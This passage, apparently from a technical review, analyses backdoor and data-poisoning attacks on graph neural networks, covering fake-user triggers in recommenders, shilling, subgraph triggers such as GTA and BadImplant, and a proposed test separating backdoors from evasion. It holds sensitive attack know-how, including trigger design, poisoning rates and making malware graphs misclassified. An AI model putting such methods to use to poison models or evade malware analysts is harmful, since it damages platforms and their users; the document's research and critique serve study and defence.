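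Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their attack with a single fake user by having a trained network generate the fake user's vector. They don't explain how a live platform would come to use that vector.

Schnabel, Wan and Yang (2022), in *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*, reviewed 223 papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that most proposed recommenders could not handle new users or items. They write that a platform can compute a new user's vector from features, such as demographic data, or by aggregating the vectors of items the user has interacted with. Neither method has to reduce accuracy much. Ragesh, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2021), in *User Embedding based Neighborhood Aggregation Method for Inductive Recommendation*, simplified LightGCN so that it learns only user vectors and derives the item vectors from them. With an added step for new users, its recommendations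 were nearly as good in the inductive setting as in the transductive one.

Aggregation gives the fake user a vector immediately, but it limits which vectors the attacker can choose. Suppose a shop sells three items with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and represents each user by the average of the items they bought. No set of purchases can give a fake user the vector (−1, 2). Li and colleagues' generator has no such restriction on the 64 numbers it produces. On a platform that aggregates, the attacker would have to search for purchases whose average is close to the desired vector.

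Some methods give the fake user a vector but leave it with no influence on anyone else. Yusupov, Rakhuba and Frolov (2025), in *Ultra Fast Warm Start Solution for Graph Recommendations*, work with UltraGCN, a recommender that replaces message passing with fixed factors based on each node's number of interactions. When a user has new interactions, they keep all item vectors frozen and solve for the user vector that best reproduces that user's history:

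$$\min_{e_u} \lVert a_u^T - \beta_u e_u^T V^T B_I \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a_u$ lists the user's interactions, V holds the item vectors, and $\beta_u$ and $B_I$ are the fixed factors for the user and the items. Computing the exact solution took between 0.006 and 0.145 seconds per user on four datasets. The formula needs only the user's interactions, so it should also work for a new account. But the item vectors and all other users' vectors don't change, so a fake user who joins this way can't affect anyone else's recommendations or serve as a trigger until the platform retrains.

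Large platforms add further obstacles for an attacker. *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that computes vectors from features, including a user's recent interactions, so it can handle users who were not in the training data. Meta rebuilds the graph every three hours, and the vectors reflect new activity after about two hours.

A fake user would still struggle to act as a trigger there. The system keeps user-to-user edges for only about 100 million users, whom Meta selects by business value. It then chooses each node's 50 most important neighbours from a core graph that contains only nodes with neighbours of their own type. A new account of little business value would probably fall outside that core. It would then receive a vector but send no messages to the items it had bought, although its purchases would still enter the training data.

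VK's recommender assigns each user three rows of a shared table by hashing the user's ID. The table has about 2.1 million rows for 194 million users, so roughly 280 accounts share each row. Other people's data have therefore already shaped a new account's vector, and the attacker has little control over it. The system also samples only 30 neighbours per node at each step. A fake friend has a 10% chance of being sampled if the target has 300 friends, and a 0.3% chance if the target has 10,000.

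An attacker could instead register the fake user before training, let the platform learn a vector for it, and add the edge to the target item later. LightGCN would use the new edge as soon as the platform reran message passing, without further training. Li and colleagues don't test this variant, and ordinary training may not give the fake user a vector useful to the attacker.

### Retraining and shilling attacks

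The new-user problem disappears once the platform retrains, and platforms differ greatly in how soon they do so. In 2022, Schnabel and colleagues wrote that platforms refreshed their models only every couple of days or weeks because training was expensive. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) describes both full retraining on old and new data together and fine-tuning the old parameters on new data alone. VK periodically retrains from scratch, and a single run takes 63 hours.

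Other systems learn from new interactions within minutes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the parameters in the vector tables of a production recommender at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, changed within ten minutes. They also cite evidence that delays of over five minutes reduce user engagement. These models look up vectors in tables instead of passing messages over a graph, but the commercial pressure for fresh recommendations applies to graph models too.

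*LiGNN* (2024) describes a LinkedIn system that reruns its trained GNN in near real time when a member interacts with a post or job. This recomputes vectors without retraining the model, so a trigger could take effect there before the model had trained on it.

Once the model has trained on the trigger, the attack may be no more than shilling. In a shilling attack, fake users interact with the target item and often with other items that the target audience likes. Li and colleagues ran five shilling attacks for comparison. The simplest, from 2004, adds random fake users equal to 20% of the real ones, or about 6,000 accounts on Gowalla, and it got target items into the top ten for 27% of the target users. AutoAttack, a 2023 method that models its fake users on the target users and learns which items to link them to, reached 87% with a 10% share of fake users.

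The share of the top 20 recommendations that matched users' real interactions fell from 0.53 to 0.36 under the random attack and to 0.37 under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues were proposing a competing attack, so these figures may understate the damage shilling can do.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a shop's recommender and adds a fake user as the trigger. After the shop retrains the model, the target item appears in the target users' lists. The backdoor may have caused this, but fake purchases can promote an item in a clean model too, so nobody can tell the cause from the outcome alone.

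Retraining also affects how long a backdoor might last. Meta builds each graph from 24 hours of activity, so a fake purchase leaves the graph after a day, although the continuously trained model may retain some of its effect. VK trains on three years of interactions, so the same poisoned examples could be used to train each new model.

### A test for calling something a backdoor

Two conditions separate a backdoor from its neighbours. First, the effect must need both the poisoned model and the trigger. This requires four measurements of the attack success rate (ASR), with and without poisoning and with and without the trigger. A simple summary is

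$$I = s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}$$

where the first index is 1 if the model is poisoned and the second is 1 if the trigger is present. If poisoning and trigger each add a few points on their own, I removes both contributions and leaves what only the combination produces. For the four rates on Zhang and colleagues' Twitter data (82%, 28%, 24% and 19%), I is 49 percentage points.

Second, the attacker must be able to present the trigger at a time and on an input of their choice, using only the access a real attacker has. The trigger must take effect without further training. If the platform trains continuously, a tester can check this by freezing a copy of the model, adding the trigger, and recomputing the outputs.

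Three invented cases show how the test works. An antivirus company classifies programs from graphs of which functions call each other, and the trigger is six unused functions that call each other in a fixed pattern. A social network labels accounts as spam or genuine, and the trigger is three fake accounts with ordinary profiles that follow a spam account. A shop recommends products, and the trigger is a fake user who buys a certain pair of headphones. In each case the attacker has already poisoned the training data.

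| Outcome the attacker wants | Neither | Trigger only | Poisoning only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware gets the label "safe" | 8% | 11% | 9% | 90% | 78 points |
| Spam account gets the label "genuine" | 10% | 62% | 11% | 70% | 7 points |
| Target user sees the headphones, before retraining | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Target user sees the headphones, after retraining | 1% | 24% | 1% | 25% | 1 point |

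The malware case is a backdoor attack because neither the poisoning nor the functions have much effect alone, and the malware author can compile the functions into any new program.

The attacker in the spam case can also present the trigger at any time, but the three followers cause a clean model to misclassify the account nearly as often as the poisoned one. Message passing mixes their ordinary profiles into the spam account's vector regardless of the training data. This is therefore mostly an evasion attack, which an ASR of 70% would not show without the clean model's rate for comparison.

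The headphones attack meets neither condition. The fake purchase has almost no effect until the shop retrains, and after that it works equally well without the earlier poisoning, so the attack is shilling. It would be a backdoor if, as soon as the shop recomputed its vectors, the poisoned model showed the headphones to 25% of target users while the clean model still showed them to 1%.

### Four attackers and what each would need

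In all three cases, the attacker contributes data. They need enough accounts to reach the required poisoning rate, and those accounts must get past the platform's checks for fakes. UGBA's attacker can also read the training data, which is realistic for a public citation network but not for a shop, because shops keep customers' purchases private. However, an attacker who can add data before training can usually add a trigger afterwards by the same route.

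An attacker who publishes a pre-trained model controls all of its parameters but nothing that happens after release. The attack works only if a victim chooses that model, the backdoor survives any further training on the victim's own data, and the attacker can insert the trigger. LightGCN is poorly suited to this attack because its parameters are the vectors of one platform's users and items, which are useless to another platform. A model that works from features is more plausible, as is a classifier for molecules or programs.

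In federated training, several participants train a joint model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which combines them. An attacker has to be one of the participants, and the malicious change must still have an effect after the server combines the updates. A plain average over 20 participants reduces one participant's change to a twentieth of its size. The attacker can enlarge the change to compensate, but the server can spot an unusually large update more easily.

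The fourth attacker runs the training, as an insider or a contractor, and can change the data, the loss and the finished parameters. Li and colleagues train their trigger generator and the recommender together under one loss, so strictly speaking their results apply to this attacker, not to someone who only registers a fake user.

An insider who can edit the live rankings has little need for a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to a contractor who loses access after delivering the model and can then reach the platform only as an ordinary customer. The contractor's fake user still faces the new-user problem, unless the contractor registered the account before training and put a suitable vector for it in the model.

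## A fixed subgraph as trigger for a whole graph

An attacker who can submit whole graphs, such as a malware author, still needs a few trigger nodes to have enough influence on the readout. How far these nodes move the graph vector depends on the readout type and the size of the host graph.

### How far t nodes move the graph vector

Suppose the host has n nodes whose final vectors average μ, and the attacker adds t nodes whose final vectors average τ. With a mean readout, the graph vector changes from μ to (nμ + tτ)/(n + t), so it moves by

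$$\frac{t}{n+t}\,(\tau - \mu)$$

If the attacker rewires t existing nodes instead of adding new ones, the graph keeps its n nodes and the factor becomes t/n. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives this form. Three added nodes make up 3.8% of the enlarged graph if the host has 75 nodes, the average in a graph version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They make up 0.6% if the host has 508, the average in Reddit-Multi-5k, a dataset of online discussions.

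A sum readout changes by tτ regardless of n. With a maximum readout, each entry of the graph vector becomes the larger of the host's highest value and the trigger's highest value for that entry. In the following example, each node has a single number, and the host's nodes have a mean of 1 and a maximum of 4.

| Host and readout | No trigger | Three nodes of value 10 added | Three nodes of value 3 added |
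|---|---|---|---|
| 75 nodes, mean | 1 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 75 nodes, sum | 75 | 105 | 84 |
| 75 nodes, maximum | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 508 nodes, mean | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 508 nodes, sum | 508 | 538 | 517 |
| 508 nodes, maximum | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The stronger trigger adds 30 to the sum in either host, so host size does not dilute its contribution. But 30 more ordinary nodes would also add 30, and graphs in a real dataset can easily differ in size by that much. The maximum changes only if a trigger node has a higher value than every host node, and one node of value 10 changes it as much as three do. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes the same properties in the step that combines neighbours, where a maximum keeps only the extremes and a mean stays the same if every value occurs twice as often. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proved that a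 sum can preserve the full collection of values if the network first encodes them suitably.

An attacker usually can't choose the readout. According to *Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (2022), the choice between mean, maximum and sum in published models often seems arbitrary, and some models use two or all three. The mean is common enough that an attacker has to plan for it. For instance, the target model in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) is a three-layer GCN with a mean readout.

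The formula leaves out message passing, through which the trigger also changes the vectors of host nodes. If the attacker links the trigger to a host node with eight neighbours, it changes the vectors of that node and all eight neighbours in a two-layer network. In a 75-node host with three trigger nodes, the trigger then affects 12 of 78 vectors, though most of them only slightly.

A small shift can still be a strong signal if the shifted entry of the graph vector varies little between clean graphs. Suppose the trigger moves one entry by 0.05. If that entry has a standard deviation of 0.005 across clean graphs, the shift is ten times as large as the normal variation, and training can give the entry a large weight. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the shift would be too small for the classifier to use. A distinctive trigger can therefore compensate for having only a small share of the graph's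 nodes.

### A random subgraph and a false label

Zhang and colleagues chose a large trigger. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker generates a random subgraph with t nodes by the Erdős–Rényi method, which links each pair of nodes independently with probability ρ. The expected density, meaning the share of pairs with an edge, is therefore ρ.
2. In a fraction of the training graphs, the attacker picks t nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. Their edges to the rest of the graph remain.
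3. The attacker relabels these graphs as the target class, and after training makes the same replacement in any graph that should receive that label.

By default, t is 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, ρ is 0.8 and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. This gives 3 trigger nodes and about 22 poisoned graphs on Bitcoin, 13 nodes and about 49 graphs on Twitter, and 15 nodes and about 166 graphs on COLLAB, a dataset of researchers' collaboration networks, each labeled with one of three fields of physics. Zhang and colleagues use a random pattern because a defender could search for a complete subgraph, although a complete subgraph would be more distinctive.

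The attack success rate (ASR) was 75% on COLLAB, 78% on Bitcoin and 82% on Twitter, and clean accuracy fell by two or three percentage points. These results are for GIN, a network that sums the vectors of neighbouring nodes. On Twitter, the ASR was 81% for SAGPool and 84% for HGP-SL, two other classifiers. Enlarging the trigger to 30% of the average graph raised the ASR on Twitter to 90%.

The trigger covers a fifth of the nodes but adds relatively few edges. Its 13 nodes form 78 pairs. In an average Twitter graph, about 41 of these pairs already have an edge, and in the trigger about 62 do, so the replacement adds about 21 edges to a graph that has about 1,000. Each node's only feature is its degree, so the classifier has to recognise the trigger from its edges and the resulting degrees.

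The model probably does not memorise the exact trigger pattern. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger of the same size and density for every graph, the ASR on Twitter was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers are so similar in structure that the model responds to them in the same way. Triggers from two other random-graph methods, whose output looks more like natural networks, did worse than Erdős–Rényi triggers of the same density.

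The trigger also has to differ from the graph around it. Zhang and colleagues deleted random edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density between 0.1 and 0.5, with a trigger density of 0.3. The ASR tended to fall as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped at 0.3, where the trigger's density matched the graphs' average.

Wang and colleagues later reran the attack with triggers of only four nodes, again poisoning 5% of the training graphs. The attack success rate, averaged over three classifiers (GCN, GIN and SAGPool), ranged from 26% to 94%.

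| Dataset | Classes | Average nodes | Trigger's share of nodes | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 2 | 15.7 | 25% | 80% |
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 2 | 16.9 | 24% | 75% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 6 | 32.6 | 12% | 31% |
| PROTEINS (proteins) | 2 | 39.1 | 10% | 60% |

The trigger worked better in the two datasets with small graphs, as expected if larger graphs dilute it. The comparison is rough because ENZYMES has six classes, so fewer graphs end up in the target class by mistake, and because its training half contains only 300 graphs, 15 of which carried the trigger.

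### How much of the success is the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues also ran their controls on COLLAB, and the table shows the results alongside those for Bitcoin and Twitter. The last row gives I, the part of the ASR that requires both poisoning and the trigger.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Poisoning only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Trigger only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
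| Both (the ASR) | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| I | 22 points | 49 points | 11 points |

The three ASRs are within seven percentage points of each other, but the backdoor's contribution is more than four times as large on Twitter as on COLLAB. On COLLAB, the trigger sends 52% of the graphs to the target class even when the model has never trained on it, and poisoning adds another 23 points. An attacker with access only to test graphs could therefore get more than two-thirds of the reported success through evasion.

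Zhang and colleagues explain the COLLAB figures by the size of the target class, which has 48% of the training graphs. A classifier that makes more errors will assign many of the misclassified graphs to the largest class. This is plausible, but the trigger also makes graphs denser, and denser graphs may look more like the target class. They used the same target class throughout, so measuring the trigger-only rate for the other two classes would help to separate these explanations.

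The Bitcoin figures are also imprecise because only 110 test graphs belong to the other class. Most of the four rates have a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues don't report such controls for their rerun. The attack reached an ASR of 51.5% on PROTEINS with a GCN whose clean accuracy was 75.6%, so ordinary errors and a trigger that only confuses the model could account for much of that rate. An ASR close to 100% is stronger evidence of a backdoor, but only if the trigger alone doesn't produce a similar rate.

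### Where to put the trigger

Random placement is simple, but some other choice of nodes might work better or be harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the nodes of highest degree, those of lowest degree and the most densely connected group:

| ASR | Random | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Densely connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 78% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| Twitter | 82% | 68% | 55% | 28% |
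| COLLAB | 76% | 76% | 74% | 76% |

Trigger placement made little difference on Bitcoin and COLLAB. On Twitter, placing the trigger in the densely connected group gave 28%, the same rate as for a poisoned model without a trigger. The backdoor may have disappeared because replacing the connections in an already dense group with a dense subgraph changes few edges. The similar results across placements on COLLAB also fit the control experiment, because the trigger's effect on that dataset depends less on what the model learned from the poisoned graphs.

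Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, instead chose the nodes by their importance to the prediction, which they estimated with the tool GNNExplainer. They kept the original attack's trigger size, density and poisoning rate.

| ASR | Random | Most important nodes | Least important nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
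| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook activity, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook activity, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Placing the trigger on the least important nodes worked about as well as placing it on random ones, or slightly better. Xu and colleagues argue that a defender is less likely to notice a trigger there, although they didn't test this against a detector. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of nodes. They suggest that GIN learns the trigger better than GraphSAGE because it can represent graph structure in more detail. Both datasets have two classes, so without controls the 64% to 70% for GraphSAGE on Facebook is hard to interpret.

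### Several triggers in one model

Each of these attacks has one trigger and one target class. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) plant several triggers in the same model, each with its own target class, so the attacker can choose at test time which label a graph receives. They also add the trigger's nodes to the host graph instead of rewiring its existing nodes.

For each target class, the attacker generates an Erdős–Rényi subgraph as the trigger. If the dataset has node features, the attacker draws the trigger nodes' features at random between the lowest and highest values. The attacker draws them once per trigger, so every poisoned graph receives the same features and edges. If the dataset has no features, each node's degree serves as its feature. The attacker then takes a fraction r of the training graphs from every class except the target class, connects the trigger to a random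 node in each by a single edge, and changes their labels to the target class.

The default settings are three triggers and r = 5%. A trigger has 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, or 10% if the graphs average more than 150 nodes. Its density is 0.8 for datasets with node features and 0.2 for the two Reddit datasets, which have none. The researchers found the lower value by cross-validation, so an attacker would have to train several models to find it.

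The 5% applies to each class and each trigger separately, so the attacker alters much more of the training data than in the attack of Zhang and colleagues. With m triggers and c classes of equal size, the number of poisoned graphs as a share of the original training set is

$$m \cdot r \cdot \frac{c-1}{c}$$

For three triggers and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs that others have converted into graphs, this is 13.5%, or about 6,000 of 45,000 graphs. With ten triggers it is 45%. Khan and colleagues varied the number of triggers and the fraction r in separate experiments, but the results form one series when sorted by the total share:

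| Triggers | r | Poisoned graphs, as share of training set | Mean ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | – | 52.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 13.5% | 99.9% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 99.9% | 51.2% |
| 8 | 5% | 36% | 99.9% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 40.5% | 99.95% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 45% | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 54% | 99.98% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 81% | 100% | 41.2% |

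Clean accuracy falls steadily as the total amount of poisoning grows, whether from more triggers or more graphs per trigger. Extra triggers therefore seem to reduce accuracy mainly because they need more poisoned graphs, and there is little sign that they interfere with each other. An attacker who wanted all ten triggers could probably use a much smaller r, since 1% was enough for three.

The missing trigger-only control matters less here. A clean model might by chance classify graphs containing one trigger as the target class, but it is very unlikely to do so for ten triggers with ten different targets. However, Khan and colleagues insert the triggers in every test graph, including those that already belong to the target class. A model unaffected by the triggers would therefore score around 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset, rather than 0%.

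### Replacement against injection

In matrix form, replacement overwrites some entries of the host's adjacency matrix A, which records the edges. Injection leaves A intact and adds rows and columns around it. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) writes this as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & C^T \\ C & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ F \end{bmatrix}$$

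where B holds the edges among the new nodes, C their edges to the host, and F their features, which go below the host's features X. In BadImplant, C contains a single 1 by default. Injection itself was not new, as UGBA had used it for nodes, and *Link-Backdoor* (2022) had used it for link prediction specifically to avoid modifying the existing graph.

Khan and colleagues ran both methods with three triggers on five datasets:

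| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Replacement: ASRs | Replacement: clean accuracy | Injection: lowest ASR | Injection: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 2.5%, 21.9%, 78.1% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 99.3%, 99.0%, 99.5% | 51.7% | 99.9% | 51.8% |
| ENZYMES | 59.2% | 19.8%, 14.0%, 75.5% | 25.0% | 89.0% | 55.8% |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.6% | 58.5%, 87.0%, 57.1% | 48.7% | 98.7% | 49.1% |
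| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.6% | 64.0%, 82.3%, 37.4% | 56.5% | 96.4% | 56.3% |

They conclude that replacement fails because the triggers interfere with each other and distort the host graphs. The figures support the first part to some extent. If a model detected a trigger but couldn't distinguish between the three, it would divide its predictions among the three target classes in the same proportions whichever trigger was present, and the three ASRs would add up to about 100%. They add up to 102.5% on MNIST and 109.3% on ENZYMES. The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues drew a new trigger for every graph gives similar support. If a model treats random subgraphs of equal size and density as interchangeable, it can't assign them to different classes.

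But the drop in clean accuracy on MNIST, from 90.6% to 18.1%, needs another explanation. Poisoning 13.5% of the graphs shouldn't reduce accuracy that much, and the same method with the same settings reduced it by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. The training may have failed on MNIST and ENZYMES, which would make those two rows poor evidence against replacement in general.

The Reddit rows are more informative because clean accuracy barely changed. The three ASRs in these rows add up to 203% and 184%, so the models could partly tell the replacement triggers apart. Injected triggers are probably easier to tell apart. A replacement trigger's nodes keep their edges to the rest of the host, so their degrees differ from graph to graph. An injected trigger has one edge to the host, so nearly all its nodes have the same degree in every graph and contribute nearly the same vectors to the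 readout.

Node features may also confound the comparison on the datasets that have them. Injection adds nodes with random features. Khan and colleagues use the same size, density and poisoning settings for both methods but don't specify whether the rewired nodes also receive new features. If the rewired nodes keep their original features, injection has an advantage unrelated to leaving the host intact.

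The place where an injected trigger attaches seems to matter little. On Reddit-Multi-12k, attaching it to the node of highest or lowest degree, or to the most or least similar node, gave ASRs between 97.8% and 99.4%. In Khan and colleagues' main results for the same dataset, random attachment did no better, at 98.7% to 99.6%, but reduced clean accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 for the alternatives. They also credit random attachment with an ASR above 99.89% and a clean accuracy drop of 0.75 points, but those figures are for CIFAR-10. Using up to five edges instead of one made no difference on CIFAR-10.

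Injection suits attackers on social networks, who can add fake accounts but can't rewire other people's connections. It is less realistic for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 graphs, whose nodes are patches of an image. Software computes these graphs from the image, so an attacker who can only edit the image can't add an extra patch with an arbitrary position and colour.

### Why two or three nodes are enough on CIFAR-10

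Khan and colleagues also reduced the trigger on CIFAR-10 from 20% of the average graph to 2%. The three ASRs were still 99.5%, 99.3% and 99.0%, although diluting the trigger from about 17% of the enlarged graph to 2% should have hurt the attack badly. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points for triggers from 2% to 30%, with no clear trend.

The randomly drawn node features are the most likely reason, although this is an inference from the reported settings and Khan and colleagues did not test it. The average CIFAR-10 graph has 117.6 nodes, so a trigger of 2% has two or three. Two nodes are either linked or not, which gives only two possible patterns for three triggers. Three nodes allow four patterns, but at a density of 0.8 the chance that three random triggers all differ is about 13%. Yet the model sent each trigger to its own target class at least 99% of the time. It can hardly have distinguished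 the triggers by their edges, so it must have used the node features.

The node features could also explain how the trigger's signal survives the readout. Each node has five features, which describe the colour and position of its patch. In a real image, linked patches lie close together and often have similar colours. Trigger nodes with random values can link a position at the top left to one at the bottom right, in colours that don't occur together. If training produces a hidden unit that is 10 on such nodes and almost 0 on all others, three trigger nodes raise its mean over the graph from about 0 to 0.25. Although 0.25 is small, no clean graph comes near it, so a large weight in the final layer can turn it into a confident prediction.

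Two other results fit this account. On CIFAR-10, every ASR stayed above 99.7% when the trigger's density was changed from 20% to 100%, so the edges seem to matter little there even for larger triggers. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that GTA-t, a version of the GTA attack that uses only the trigger's edges, was largely ineffective in its graph-classification experiments.

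Triggers can also overcome dilution without random features. On the Reddit graphs, which have no features, injection reached at least 96.4% with triggers of 10%. The average graph in Reddit-Multi-12k has 391 nodes and 457 edges, so a typical node has two or three neighbours. The trigger has about 39 nodes with seven or eight neighbours each, and it adds about 148 edges, a third of what the host had. Such a block is probably as unusual for the model as random colours in an image. The attack was also much more sensitive to its settings on the Reddit graphs. Triggers of 20% worked best at densities of 2% to 10%, and triggers of 5% needed densities of 10% to 20%.

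The readout could also matter. Khan and colleagues don't name the one they used, and a maximum readout would not dilute the trigger. A direct test would be to repeat the experiment at 2% with a mean readout and with trigger features copied from real nodes of the host. If the random features are responsible, the ASR should fall sharply.

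## Triggers fitted to each graph, and poisoning without false labels

Zhang et al. and Khan et al. each generate one random trigger and insert it unchanged into every graph they poison. This takes little computation, but a trigger that stands out in one graph may have little effect in another, and a defender who finds it once can search for it in the others. Both attacks also need false labels, which an attacker can't supply if the dataset's owner does the labelling.

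### How GTA builds a trigger

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) introduced GTA to address the first problem. GTA later served as a baseline for UGBA. The attacker publishes a pre-trained GNN that turns a graph into a vector. A victim downloads it, adds a small classifier and trains the combined model on their own labelled graphs. The attacker has a sample of similar graphs, by default 1% of the victim's dataset, but doesn't know which classifier the victim will add.

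To make a trigger for one graph, the attacker starts from a small subgraph at a random place in it. An attention network computes a vector $z_i$ for each node of the subgraph, which reflects the node's features and its surroundings. Two functions turn these vectors into the trigger's edges and features:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i,\ W_c z_j) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

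Suppose $W_c$ maps the vectors of three nodes to (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine is 0.8 for the first and second nodes, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third, so the trigger is a chain of three nodes. In another graph, the same matrices might produce a triangle. By training $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$, the attacker gets a trigger generator instead of a single trigger.

The trigger then replaces a subgraph with the same number of nodes. To change the host graph as little as possible, the attacker looks for the subgraph that needs the fewest added or deleted edges to match the trigger. The trigger and the best subgraph to replace depend on each other, so the attacker alternates between generating a trigger from the current subgraph and finding the subgraph closest to that trigger, for a limited number of rounds.

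Training has two levels, as in UGBA, which came later. With ω for the generator's parameters and θ for the model's:

$$\min_{\omega}\ L_{atk}(\theta^*, \omega) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{ret}(\theta)$$

$L_{atk}$ is the average distance between the vectors of triggered graphs from other classes and those of clean graphs from the target class. $L_{ret}$ is the average distance between the vectors that the new and original models give the same clean graph. Both losses use graph vectors instead of predictions because the attacker can't see the classifier. If the target class lies around (4, 0) and the trigger moves a graph's vector from (0, 3) to (3, 1), its distance to the class falls from 5 to 1.4, and most classifiers would then give the graph the target label. In one experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.4% with a neural classifier, 99.5% with naive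 Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest.

Xi and colleagues alternate short updates of the model and the generator, as in UGBA, but also retrain the model thoroughly at intervals, for example every 20 rounds. At the end, the attacker can refit a classifier for the original pre-training task so that the published model achieves its stated accuracy.

The printed equations seem to omit a step. $L_{ret}$ doesn't contain the trigger and is already zero at the original parameters, so minimising it would never change the model. The generator would then only search for adversarial perturbations of a clean model. The actual program presumably also trains the model on triggered graphs, since Xi and colleagues describe models that use part of their capacity to recognise triggers. Their main results don't include the trigger-only control that would settle whether it does.

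### Results on whole graphs and on nodes

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two triggers that are the same in every graph. The simpler one is a complete subgraph whose nodes share one optimised feature vector. The other has optimised edges and separate optimised features for each node.

| Task and dataset | Fixed complete subgraph | Fixed optimised subgraph | GTA | GTA's clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
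| Graphs: WinMal (Windows programs) | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| Graphs: AIDS, model pre-trained on Toxicant | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.4 points |
| Graphs: Toxicant, model pre-trained on AIDS | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| Nodes: Bitcoin (transactions) | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 0.9 points |
| Nodes: Facebook (pages) | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 2.4 points |

AIDS and Toxicant are datasets of molecules. The target class was always the smallest one, which makes accidental successes rarer. On Toxicant, that class contains only 13% of the graphs, so ordinary misclassifications can't explain much of the 99.8% success rate.

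The program graphs in WinMal average 606 nodes. Xi and colleagues used triggers of two to six nodes in their graph-classification experiments, so even the largest covered only about 1% of an average WinMal graph. Larger triggers worked better, but GTA depended less on trigger size than the fixed triggers did. The readout dilutes the trigger's effect, but this is a smaller obstacle for this attacker, who can optimise the trigger's features and adjust the model's parameters to respond to them.

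The lower rates on nodes don't mean that node classifiers are harder to backdoor, because the attack may have to change many labels at once, whereas in graph classification it has to change only one. The attacker replaces a chosen subgraph of the one large graph with a trigger, which is meant to make the model assign the target class to every unlabelled node within K steps, where K is the number of layers. The ASR is the share of these nodes that receive the target class. A Facebook page in the dataset has 17 links on average, so a few trigger nodes may have to change the labels of hundreds of others. When Xi and colleagues enlarged the trigger from 3 to 15 nodes, the ASR rose at first and then fell slightly, probably because a larger trigger also has more nodes within K steps.

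A later rerun of GTA in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* supports this reading. It used three datasets for each task, with triggers in a quarter of the test graphs or half of the test nodes. The ASR was 97.6% to 100% on graphs and 94.3% to almost 100% on nodes, so the gap nearly disappeared. However, the rerun also used different datasets.

The same rerun gives less support to the claim that adaptive triggers are much better than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues' random subgraph reached 94.0% to 100% on the same graphs. On PROTEINS only 56 test graphs carried a trigger, so the difference between 98.2% and 100% is one graph. On AIDS the random subgraph reached 98% to 100%, while GTA-t, which optimises only the trigger's edges, reached 48% to 62%. Neither trigger has features of its own. An optimised pattern should not do so much worse than a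 random one, so one attack's implementation or settings may be at fault.

Xi and colleagues also tested GTA on real Android apps, represented as graphs of which functions call each other. The attacker could add only calls that do nothing, so that the malware kept working. Under this restriction, the ASR was 94.3% when the attacker changed only edges, compared with 97.2% without the restriction. When the attacker could also raise the counts of certain instructions, which served as node features, the ASR was 96.2%, compared with 100%. The altered apps still ran when the researchers installed them. The researchers concede that an analyst who decompiles an app might find and remove the useless calls. The percentages are rough because the dataset has only 211 apps. Its graphs average more than 5,700 nodes, so the attack evidently works at that size.

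### Changing features and leaving the edges alone

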